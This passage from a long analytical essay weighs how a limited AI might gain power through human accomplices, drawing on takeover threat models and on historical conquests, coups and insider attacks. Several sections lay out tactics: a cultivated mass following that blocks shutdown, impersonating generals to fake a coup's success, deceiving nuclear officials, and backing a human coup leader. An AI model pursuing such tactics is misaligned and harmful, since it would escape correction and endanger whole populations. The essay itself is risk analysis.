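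In that world, governments would build secure sites with their own power supplies, so the AIs wouldn't need to set up a headquarters in secret. The sites' staff would be isolated, and some might put the nation's interests far above humanity's. The critic thinks the rivalry might lead officials to knowingly give the AIs a safe place and cooperate with them, without the AIs manipulating them. The critic also doubts that anyone could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new AI workers within a year or two, but doesn't think the argument requires that many.

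This version of Karnofsky's story makes accomplices a greater worry. Officials who think an AI is helping them beat a rival have nothing to hide from their own government, so the risk of exposure that plotters face hardly applies to them. But a government that fears sabotage would probably inspect its AI much more carefully than a landlord inspects a tenant, so the scenario depends on officials being suspicious of foreigners but not of the AI.

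### A public movement

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that is limited for most of the story. It may understand history and human psychology better than people do, and it can talk to enormous numbers of them. But it runs in one large data centre and can't move elsewhere without losing much of its ability. If it tried to build drones or a laboratory, people would notice before the project was large enough to defend.

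The post argues that the AI couldn't protect itself by winning over only the few people at the company who are able to switch it off. The company would probably split unless all the important people sided with the AI at nearly the same time. Even a completely loyal company couldn't stop a legislature, a foreign government or an angry public from intervening. According to the post, the AI must therefore make large numbers of people unwilling to see it shut down.

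Its followers can believe different things. Some take a more or less religious message literally. Others see the religion as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between AI and humanity, and the most calculating have decided that the AI will win anyway and want to be on its side. The author takes this idea of layered belief from the philosopher Leo Strauss and suspects that political parties and organised religions work in much the same way. The followers who understand more have reasons not to enlighten those who understand less. The company's managers may not believe any of it, but they like how much time people spend with the product.

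Very little of what these people do needs to be illegal. They support the AI in public, bring in their friends and object when someone proposes to restrict it. The AI still has to hide its aim, but the people it approaches have no crime to report, so it avoids much of the difficulty of secret recruitment. Some users are already devoted to chatbots, which makes the first followers easy enough to imagine.

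The weak point is the growth from devoted fans to a broad movement. The author thinks an AI could always find some low-risk way to shift beliefs a little further, and points out that individuals have risen from obscurity to lead nations and change those nations' values. But looking only at the successes overstates how often such attempts work, since far more would-be prophets failed. A movement around a computer program might also create opponents faster than supporters, and the program's owner could retrain it at any point before the movement became powerful.

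The post's author is "very uncertain" about the scenario and raises several of these problems. The scenario requires a long period in which AI can influence mass opinion but can't safely seize infrastructure or quickly improve itself. The author is confident that such a period exists, because clever people have swayed whole populations without being able to hack everything, but doesn't know how long it would last. The scenario also assumes one dominant AI. If many groups can build capable systems and there is a quicker way to take over, one of those systems will probably try that first. The author responds to the complaint that the scenario is very speculative by saying that the aim is to warn people about possible techniques.

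The post includes scores out of ten for how favourable conditions were to the threat in late 2025. AI's ability to plan and its ability to influence people each got 3, and the dominance of a single AI got 2. The difficulty of shutting AI down or severely restricting it got 8, because so many interests would oppose such measures. The scores are one person's impressions. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since late 2025, which probably raises the planning score. But such fast progress also makes a long plateau look less likely.

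The movement's success would not yet be a catastrophe. In the scenario, popular support gives the AI time and looser controls, and it pursues its real aims later by more direct means. For a catastrophe to follow, either the AI has to become much stronger in the meantime or some of its followers have to be willing to do serious harm.

### People who hand over control

An AI doesn't have to recruit anyone if people give it control for their own reasons. *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will connect the best AI they can get to every system where it saves money or lives. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, but the series represents only its individual authors' views. In one example, two investment firms use equally good AIs. Staff at one firm try to understand each recommendation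 before acting on it, while the other firm does whatever its AI recommends. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

Taking control back is then harder than giving it away. If a hospital saves a hundred patients a week without AI and two hundred with it, removing the AI looks like killing a hundred people a week. For comparison, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. After an outcry about lost production and danger to life, President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The 2003 blackout that hit New York affected 50 million people for 29 hours and may have caused 90 deaths, and about 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. Anyone who wanted to turn off AI in critical systems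 might have to ask people to accept damage on that scale to prevent something many of them didn't believe in.

The argument depends on this failure to agree. The Edison example isn't very good evidence for it, because people had little reason to accept a dangerous blackout for the sake of a tribute. In a visible emergency, governments can act fast and at great expense, as the United States did when it grounded civilian flights on 11 September 2001. The argument is stronger for a danger that grows gradually and experts disagree about, since the emergency may never become obvious.

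It also matters whether one AI has the fault or all of them do. The MIRI essay mentions that AI makes it cheaper to switch between software systems. A hospital that discovers a problem with one model might switch to a competitor's and keep saving two hundred patients a week. Switching wouldn't help if the competitor's model had the same fault, or if nobody could tell which models were safe.

The accomplices here are ordinary managers and engineers who know they are using AI but don't expect it to harm anyone. The author says that current systems aren't powerful enough to threaten humanity and assumes that later ones will be, so the AI is limited during the handover but not at the end. Still, an AI that ran a power grid could do enormous damage without becoming more intelligent, so the handover could matter even if superintelligence never arrived.

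### Killing everyone and taking control

Causing extinction would be much harder for an AI that depends on people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes a study of this threat in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

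They concluded that nuclear weapons probably wouldn't cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence. They considered a pandemic a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, but deliberate geoengineering with much stronger greenhouse gases might. It would take a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year. Overall, they judged that it would be very hard but not impossible for an AI to cause extinction.

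Vermeer lists four things the AI would need to cause human extinction, and it would fail if any were missing. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade humans to help it and hide its actions for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

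The last two requirements conflict. An AI that needs people to run chemical plants probably also needs them to maintain its power supply, and it would be killing both groups. Paid helpers would leave once money stopped buying anything, and deceived ones would start to notice what was happening. One writer who thinks AI could defeat humanity fairly easily similarly considers automating the economy harder than killing people. The full RAND report assumes that an AI would need generally capable robots to spread a pathogen widely enough. Critics answer that it could hire or persuade people instead, which seems plausible for the beginning of such a project but much less so for the end. A limited AI is less able to cause extinction than any smaller catastrophe.

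A group that works on existential risk objected to the study's starting point, arguing that an AI could take control first and kill people later. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million inhabitants, or roughly one in 8,000. An AI in control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons, possibly under a false pretext, and use them against everyone else.

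This is a fair objection to treating the study as general reassurance about AI. But the army that invaded Rotterdam had to kill few people when it could obviously go on to bomb other cities, whereas a limited AI has no army unless people agree to serve in it. If the AI took control first, it would no longer have to kill everyone at once, but it would need soldiers and officials to obey it for years, and the earlier arguments about divided opponents and coups would apply to it.

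Vermeer's team also deliberately excluded anything short of extinction, so the study offers little on smaller catastrophes. The full report treats it as a serious risk that an AI might use deception to influence people with authority over nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would be a global catastrophe even if many people survived it. The AI might need to deceive only a few officials, who wouldn't know they were helping it, and it wouldn't need anyone's obedience afterwards unless it cared about its own survival. This looks considerably easier for a limited AI than causing extinction or gaining lasting control.

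### The need for cooperation as a safeguard

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the reverse case, in which a human leader seeks power and AI takes the place of human accomplices. According to the report, even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. A leader with AI systems that could do all these jobs, and that obeyed only that leader, would no longer need these people. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have no effect, and the leader could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.

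The report gives several ways this could happen. A head of state might push for military AI that puts the leader's commands first. The head of an AI company might secretly instruct its AI systems to make the next generation loyal to one person. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including ones that armies later buy. A few executives or officials might keep the best systems for weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves. In all these cases, fewer people would be able to refuse an order or tell anyone about it.

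If Forethought is right, needing many people to cooperate is a safeguard that most societies have never had to build deliberately. It should restrain a limited AI at least as much as a human leader, because the AI has no workforce of its own to use if its helpers reveal the plan or change their minds.

Dictators have usually found enough people to help them, so the need for cooperation clearly doesn't prevent dictatorship, though it limits what a ruler can do and how safely. This safeguard may be weakest during a coup, when it matters most, because a coup requires far fewer people than running the country afterwards. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. The safeguard doesn't work at all against an act that one person can carry out alone, so it protects a country better when a disaster would require a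 hundred officials to each do their part than when any one of them could cause it.

Many of Forethought's recommendations are meant to preserve the need for cooperation after AI has taken over much of the work. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, which would partly replace the check that reluctant soldiers provide now. Reliable refusals would protect well against a human plotter. They would offer much less protection against a misaligned AI, because the country would be relying on the same AI that might attempt the coup to refuse.

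### Why the middle range matters most

The AI in Forethought's scenario surpasses the best human experts at the skills a coup requires, so human accomplices matter less and less. A much weaker AI that can't keep a plan going for more than an hour or so would get little out of any helpers it found. Accomplices should therefore matter most to an AI between these two, which can find and direct people but can't yet replace them. Turchin and Denkenberger argue more broadly in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's power.

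The scenarios differ a good deal in how many people the AI needs and in when it can do without them.

| Scenario | People the AI needs | What they think they are doing | When it no longer needs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter | One | Running an errand or giving in to blackmail | After about a week |
| Karnofsky's cautious world | A few, then more | Business, or joining the likely winner | Once its own sites are safe from attack |
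| The 2036 critique | Staff of a national project | Beating a rival country | Once it can resist the state that houses it |
| *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* | A large part of the public | Supporting a movement they like | Once a shutdown can't stop it |
| *Takeover Not Required* | Managers and engineers everywhere | Using the best product available | Once it has its own power and supplies |

In every row, the AI eventually stops being limited or at least stops needing people, so none of the scenarios has an AI ruling the world while still weak and dependent. This doesn't prove that such an outcome is impossible, since writers who expect superintelligence have little reason to write about an AI that never reaches it. But the scenarios mostly support the modest claim that accomplices could help a limited AI survive until it is much stronger. The main exception is a catastrophe that doesn't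 require the AI to manage what follows, such as a war started by a few deceived officials.

The middle range could also last longer than the concern about fast progress in *Memetic Cocoon* suggests. An AI enters the range when it becomes good at planning and dealing with people, but it leaves only when it can get electricity, chips and repairs without human help. An AI could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still need a technician to replace a cooling pump. The range could therefore persist while AI research continues to advance, as long as robots and factories lag behind. A sufficiently clever AI might shorten that lag by designing better robots.

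People can also reduce the number of accomplices an AI needs by automating their own institutions. Suppose a dangerous order needs fifty officials to carry it out, and a government replaces forty-five of them with software that follows instructions. An AI with the same abilities as before would then need only five accomplices, provided that it could fool or control the software. The government might make this change for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, just as the second investment firm in the MIRI essay earns more by following its AI's recommendations blindly.

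## History of small forces that took control of states

Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic who nicknamed the China argument, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that small groups of Europeans conquered large parts of the world in the early sixteenth century with a minuscule share of its resources. They knew little about the places they attacked and often fought each other. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He concludes that in mildly favourable circumstances, a small AI could take over the world more easily than people sometimes think.

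One clear case is enough to show that a small force can take over a state without being stronger than everyone in it combined. Famous conquests are much worse evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because far more people have heard of Cortés than of the adventurers who failed.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him for exceeding his orders, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards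 and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with only 168 soldiers, during a plague and at the end of a civil war. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards ruled through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the city. The Spaniards didn't gain complete control until 1572.

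The third commander, Afonso de Albuquerque, set out to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo says the plan to seize the ports was complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Kokotajlo hadn't heard of Albuquerque before writing the essay. Kokotajlo predicted from the first two conquests that there would be similar ones at around the same time, then searched and quickly found this one. This makes it slightly better evidence than a case Kokotajlo already knew would fit, although Kokotajlo was still looking for a success.

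### Who was using whom

If the figures for 1521 are right, Spaniards made up only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall writes that Black and native fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that the native population saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. He counts 6,000 allies with Cortés when he first reached the capital and 200,000 at the end. A Times Higher Education reviewer complained in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* that Restall sometimes attacks myths that few readers still believe, but Kokotajlo's numbers also show that local allies far outnumbered the Spaniards.

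The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a place to retreat to. They wanted to bring down an enemy, and Carballo rejects the later idea that they were traitors, because the Aztecs were a different people.

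In 1521, it would have been about as accurate to say that Tlaxcala had used the Spaniards to defeat the Aztecs as to say that the Spaniards had used Tlaxcala. But the Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century as a recognised "Indian Republic", and its leaders worked hard to show the Spanish king that they had always been loyal. Carballo explains that states in central Mexico usually let the places they defeated run their own affairs in return for tribute. The allies probably expected the Spaniards to do the same, but Spain was building an empire it would govern directly.

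The Tlaxcalans wanted the war and weren't deceived about it, but they misjudged what kind of rulers the Spanish would become. An AI's accomplices could make the same mistake even if the AI told them the truth about every step up to the victory. They would also have less evidence to judge by than the Tlaxcalans, who had at least seen other empires.

In the earlier inequality, Cortés had a very small share of the power, a, and an enormous number of helpers, h. His conquest shows that an actor doesn't need most of the power itself, though its side may still need it. The conquest also depended on a large group of people who were already organised, armed and hostile to the government. Kokotajlo described takeover similarly in a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He said that a conqueror can start small because it persuades people to obey, partly by winning battles, and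 each victory brings in allies for the next one.

### Disease, horses and steel

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers whose criticism led Kokotajlo to amend the essay, thinks disease was the main reason for the American conquests. Europeans had brought smallpox and other infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started the civil war, and by some estimates it killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. Barnett also notes that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although they had long had a technological advantage there. If Barnett is right, the conquests are better evidence of the danger of pandemics than of the danger of clever minorities.

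Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even if disease had cut the strength of the conquistadors' opponents by 90%, the conquistadors would still have beaten opponents 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that Albuquerque captured ports rather than civilisations, and that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but later withdrew it after reading three history books.

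For Mexico, the 90% figure is too high for the years of the conquest. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) examines the 1520 epidemic using sources in Spanish and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. The historian Francis Brooks had called the epidemic a mild attack like those in Europe. McCaa finds this badly wrong, because smallpox in Spain was a childhood disease, while in Mexico it struck adults and children at once and left nobody to nurse the sick. But McCaa also thinks the estimate that half the population died is too high. One of Cortés's soldiers put the deaths at more than a quarter. A society that had lost a quarter or a third of its people could still fight, as the Aztecs did for months.

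The smallpox epidemic killed leaders on both sides. Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out, died of it after eighty days in power. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to show that they were in charge, but his young successor had no time to do so before Cortés returned and won those towns over one by one. Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler who had persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés, but only after that loyalty was secure. Cortés told the Spanish king that many chieftains were dying and that local people wanted him to appoint their successors. If so, the epidemic gave him the power to fill vacant offices, which probably helped him more than a few hundred extra soldiers would have. A military history that McCaa quotes calls his victory "more political than military".

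Disease probably made a large difference in Mexico by disrupting alliances, which fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover better than Barnett's. Barnett's case is stronger for Peru, where plague and civil war struck before the Spaniards arrived. Disease may also help explain why the Spaniards came to rule their own allies. The Tlaxcalans were on the winning side, but their population collapsed, so they became steadily less able to hold the Spaniards to their promises.

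There is a similar disagreement about weapons. Kokotajlo mentions that many of the Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. But horses were a serious advantage, particularly in Peru, where small groups of cavalry routed thousands of men on foot until the Incas learned how to fight them. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home.

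This thought experiment suggests that the weapons weren't sufficient, but they may still have been necessary. Carballo relates that the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. Had the Spaniards lost those first battles, the Tlaxcalans would have had little reason to ally with them. An AI looking for powerful partners would likewise have to show that it could offer them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

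### Plassey

The East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 is a better test of what a few accomplices can do, because this time the accomplices were inside the government under attack. Bengal was one of the richest provinces of India, and its ruler, the nawab, was nominally a subject of the Mughal emperor. The Company was a private British corporation with trading posts on the coast. In June 1756 the new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive came from Madras with soldiers and a Royal Navy squadron, retook Calcutta in January 1757 and forced the nawab to sign a peace treaty.

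By then Siraj had made enemies at his own court. He had demoted Mir Jafar, one of his most senior commanders, and had threatened and insulted the Jagat Seths, the banking family that financed the government and much of Bengal's trade. Historians still argue about whether the courtiers or the Company did more to start the plot, but the bankers supported replacing Siraj, and the Company's agent at court negotiated the terms. In early June, Mir Jafar secretly signed a treaty under which the Company would help make him nawab and he would pay enormous sums to the Company, its officers and its soldiers.

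Amir Chand, a merchant who had acted as a go-between, threatened to reveal the plot to the nawab unless he got a share of the treasure. Clive had two versions of the treaty drawn up and showed Amir Chand the false one, which promised him the money and carried a forged signature of the British admiral. Siraj also suspected Mir Jafar, but he needed Mir Jafar's troops and settled for an oath of loyalty on the Koran.

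Clive marched with about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian soldiers in the Company's service, against an army of about 50,000. Mir Jafar's messages were so vague that Clive didn't know whether Mir Jafar would keep his word. Two days before the battle, Clive and a majority of his officers voted to wait, but he then changed his mind. On 23 June the two sides fired cannons at each other for hours. Rain soaked much of Siraj's gunpowder, and one of the best commanders still loyal to him was killed. Mir Jafar and two other generals, who commanded most of Siraj's army, did nothing. Siraj lost his nerve and fled, and the Company won with about twenty dead.

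Mir Jafar became nawab within a week, and his son had Siraj killed. The Company gained about £2.5 million, and Clive personally received £234,000. Mir Jafar couldn't pay everything he owed, and he needed the Company's troops to stay in power. The Company removed him in 1760, put him back in 1763, and in 1765 got the Mughal emperor to grant it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It could then use the taxes to pay for a much larger army.

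At Plassey, the accomplices hardly had to do anything. Mir Jafar only had to keep his soldiers where they were. He didn't have to persuade them to attack their ruler, and he could have claimed to be loyal if Siraj had won. In the earlier inequality, such inaction reduces u, the share of the remaining power that people actually use, without adding much to h. A frightened or ambitious official would agree to inaction more readily than to open rebellion, and an AI could ask for it too.

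The Company also needed only a handful of generals and bankers to conspire with it at Plassey, because Bengal's army followed its commanders and the government depended on a few lenders. Winning over thousands of officers one at a time would have been much harder.

### How often coups succeed

Coups provide the best figures on small groups that try to take over states, since there have been hundreds of them. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts in the dataset, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets with different definitions, and their success rates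 range from about 40% to 51%.

A success rate near one-half is high for attempts to seize a country, but these figures omit most plots that collapsed early. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* records 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54%, or 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. Nobody knows how many more plotters gave up before anyone noticed. The true rate would be only 10% if about 3,800 conspiracies never led to an attempt, which doesn't seem impossible over eighty years.

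The economist Francesco Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* (2026) that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. That is another reason for caution about the success rate, which would then measure how much risk plotters will accept rather than how fragile governments are. This behavior would also explain why the rate has stayed near one-half even as coups have become much rarer.

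An AI that didn't mind being shut down might attempt a coup at much worse odds than a colonel would accept. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But the officers it recruited would still be risking their lives, so the AI would have to find unusually reckless ones or mislead them about their chances. Each failure would also make the next group of officers harder to recruit.

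All of these attempts were by insiders. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to belong to the state, and they removed 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries from earlier lists. Albrecht and colleagues find that coups by top officers mostly rearrange the ruling group instead of replacing it, and are much more likely to succeed than coups by middle-ranking and junior officers. The 50% success rate of generals would therefore apply to an AI only if it could recruit generals.

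### Making success look certain

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed, using a dataset of 471 attempts and hundreds of hours of interviews, many with officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. The officers mostly told him that their political opinions had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and didn't want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh therefore treats coups as coordination games, like the earlier example of the battalion commanders, and not as battles or elections.

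Plotters win such a game by convincing other officers that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. Plotters rush to the radio station mainly for this purpose. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book by the historian Danny Orbach, singles out as original Singh's argument that the content of the broadcast is crucial. Plotters waste their time if they explain why their cause is just, but if they announce that everyone important has joined them, those people may actually join.

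Governments can also use this method. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials with far more troops than Boris Yeltsin tried to take power. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were decrepit and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters became unsure whether their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building.

False reports that look widely confirmed are the part of this history that should worry people most about a limited AI, because producing them takes no weapons and very little time. An AI that could imitate the voices of a dozen generals might convince each of them that the other eleven had changed sides, and it would have to keep up the deception only until they acted.

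There are good reasons to doubt that plotters can easily seize a state by controlling the message. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach thinks it is now nearly impossible for one side to silence the other. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, questions one of Singh's examples, a 1967 attempt in Ghana that nearly succeeded because the plotters had confused senior officers. It ended when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested the plotters, which Rabinowitz takes as evidence that loyalty can beat messaging.

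Orbach also criticises Singh for starting in 1950, since earlier coups show that beliefs about legitimacy limit which bluffs will work. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but nobody believed this once it was clear Hitler had survived. In February 1936, rebels in Tokyo seemed to be gaining support among senior officers until the emperor, whom hardly anyone who mattered would defy because they considered him divine, ordered the army to put them down. An AI would face a similar problem if people suspected it was behind an announcement, but it might get around this by impersonating someone they would obey.

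A small loyal force can help defeat a coup, as a more recent attempt in Niger shows. On 29 August 2026, soldiers tried to seize the presidential palace and the national television station, then retreated to a military base at the airport, allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) reports. Russian paramilitaries helped loyal troops defeat them, according to allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026). Foreign fighters under separate command have less reason than local officers to join whichever side seems to be winning, so a bluff aimed at the army might not affect them.

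### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies selecting only successful conquistadors, arguing that the Americas had only two large empires and the Spanish conquered both. But when asked about failures in the 2020 talk, Kokotajlo estimated that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. One was led by Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. He had the same kind of weapons as Cortés and some experience of Mexico, but he found no rich empire and no powerful enemies of one.

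The career of William Walker, an American adventurer, shows how quickly local alliances can reverse. Walker sailed to Nicaragua with about sixty men in 1855, invited by one side in a civil war. Within months he captured the other side's capital. He ruled through a puppet president, then made himself president in July 1856. The United States had recognised his government, and well over a thousand recruits joined him. His career up to this point looks much like Cortés's.

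But Walker had seized the property of an American shipping company that brought him recruits and supplies, and he then restored slavery. The two Nicaraguan parties stopped fighting each other and signed a pact against him. Costa Rica and other neighbouring states sent troops, and the company's owner helped cut his supply route. Walker surrendered to the US Navy in May 1857. He tried again in 1860, and a Honduran firing squad executed him. In Nicaragua, he had united his opponents before he was strong enough to withstand their combined forces.

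Modern expeditions have often failed before the fighting started. In March 2004, the former British officer Simon Mann planned to fly mercenaries to Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich country, and replace its president with an exiled politician. South African intelligence had heard of the plan beforehand. Police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and about seventy others when their plane stopped to collect weapons, and the authorities in Equatorial Guinea caught the advance party. One backer, Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, later admitted to helping pay for a helicopter even though he had begun to suspect that it was for mercenaries. He knew more than an unwitting accomplice but was not a full conspirator, and his help made no difference once others had revealed the plan.

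Operation Gideon, a 2020 attempt to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was even less secret. An American security contractor had helped train a few dozen Venezuelan exiles in Colombia. Colombian police seized some of their weapons in March, and a senior Venezuelan politician talked about the camps on television. The Associated Press published a long account of the plan two days before the first boat arrived. About sixty men went ahead with the attempt anyway. Venezuelan forces killed several and captured most of the rest, including two former American special forces soldiers.

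These failures are as selective a sample as the successes. They may be famous because they were so badly run, while competent plotters would have kept quiet. Still, they fit the earlier calculations about secrecy fairly well, since each plan required dozens of people to know something and at least one of them talked or attracted attention. Mann and the men on the boats were also outsiders with no equivalent of Mir Jafar. They had no senior officers ready to keep the army in its barracks, so a few policemen or patrol boats were enough to stop them.

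### What a limited AI could and couldn't copy

Of the methods these small forces used, an AI could most easily copy their use of existing divisions. Cortés and Clive both relied on hatred that already existed to get other people to fight for them or stand aside. An AI could look for similar grievances in far more places than any conquistador could, by reading what officers, officials and their rivals write. Pizarro had to risk his life on one country, but an AI could try many at once and give up on the hopeless ones.

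Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' diplomatic skill largely to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century, while their opponents had never dealt with such people. An AI would have no experience of taking over a state, although it could study every recorded attempt. People also lack experience, since nobody has yet had to recognise an AI that was trying to recruit generals, although they have had plenty of warning that one might.

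Much of what these adventurers did required them to be physically present. Cortés and Pizarro took emperors hostage in person, and Mir Jafar's inaction at Plassey mattered only because Clive's soldiers were there. Their presence also made their promises more believable, because an ally could see the ships, the guns and the men who would share the danger. An AI can send money in advance and hire people to stand in for it, but a general deciding whether to commit treason would want to know who would fight beside him.

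All of them also had some legal standing or a state behind them. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a powerful king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. Clive could offer a treaty in the name of a company that had traded in Bengal for generations, and he had Royal Navy ships on the river, while even Walker arrived with a contract. An AI that admitted it was an AI would have no such standing or backing, so it would probably have to work through a company or person that did.

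The most plausible way for an AI to imitate Plassey is therefore to back an ambitious human. An AI might offer a general money, planning and a convincing way to mislead the other commanders, and everyone else would see an ordinary coup. This would avoid most of the problems of legal standing and trust, but it would leave the general in charge of the soldiers. The East India Company could replace its nawab when he stopped being useful because it had its own troops in Bengal. The Spaniards likewise kept an armed force that didn't depend on their allies' goodwill. Unless somebody had put weapons under its control, an AI would have no such force, and the new ruler could switch it off.

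## Case studies of insiders and violent sects

An AI that only wanted to kill people or break something might need a scientist with laboratory access, a small group of believers, or a programmer whom other programmers trust, but it wouldn't need a general. Insiders and small groups like these have done serious harm without help from AI, in the anthrax letters of 2001, the attacks by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshee poisonings of 1984 and the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024. Aum killed the most people, 21 in its two main gas attacks. That is only local killing on the scale in the first section, but Aum was trying to kill far more people, so the reasons it failed are relevant here.

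### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 31 people tested positive for exposure, and 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre stayed closed for more than three years.

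The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Genetic tests pointed to a flask of spores that he had made and looked after. In the weeks before the attacks, fourteen people had access to the rooms where he kept it. Ivins had spent less than nine hours there outside normal working hours between January and July, but more than 31 in September alone, and he couldn't give investigators a good reason. He had also feared that his vaccine programme was about to end, and the attacks revived it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested this evidence.

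The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The review committee found that the genetic results were consistent with a link to Ivins's flask but didn't prove one, and that the Justice Department had overstated the strength of that link. Some of the mutations shared by the letters and the flask might have arisen separately, and the investigators hadn't explored that possibility rigorously. The committee had no mandate to assess the laboratory hours or the rest of the criminal case, and it took no view on anyone's guilt.

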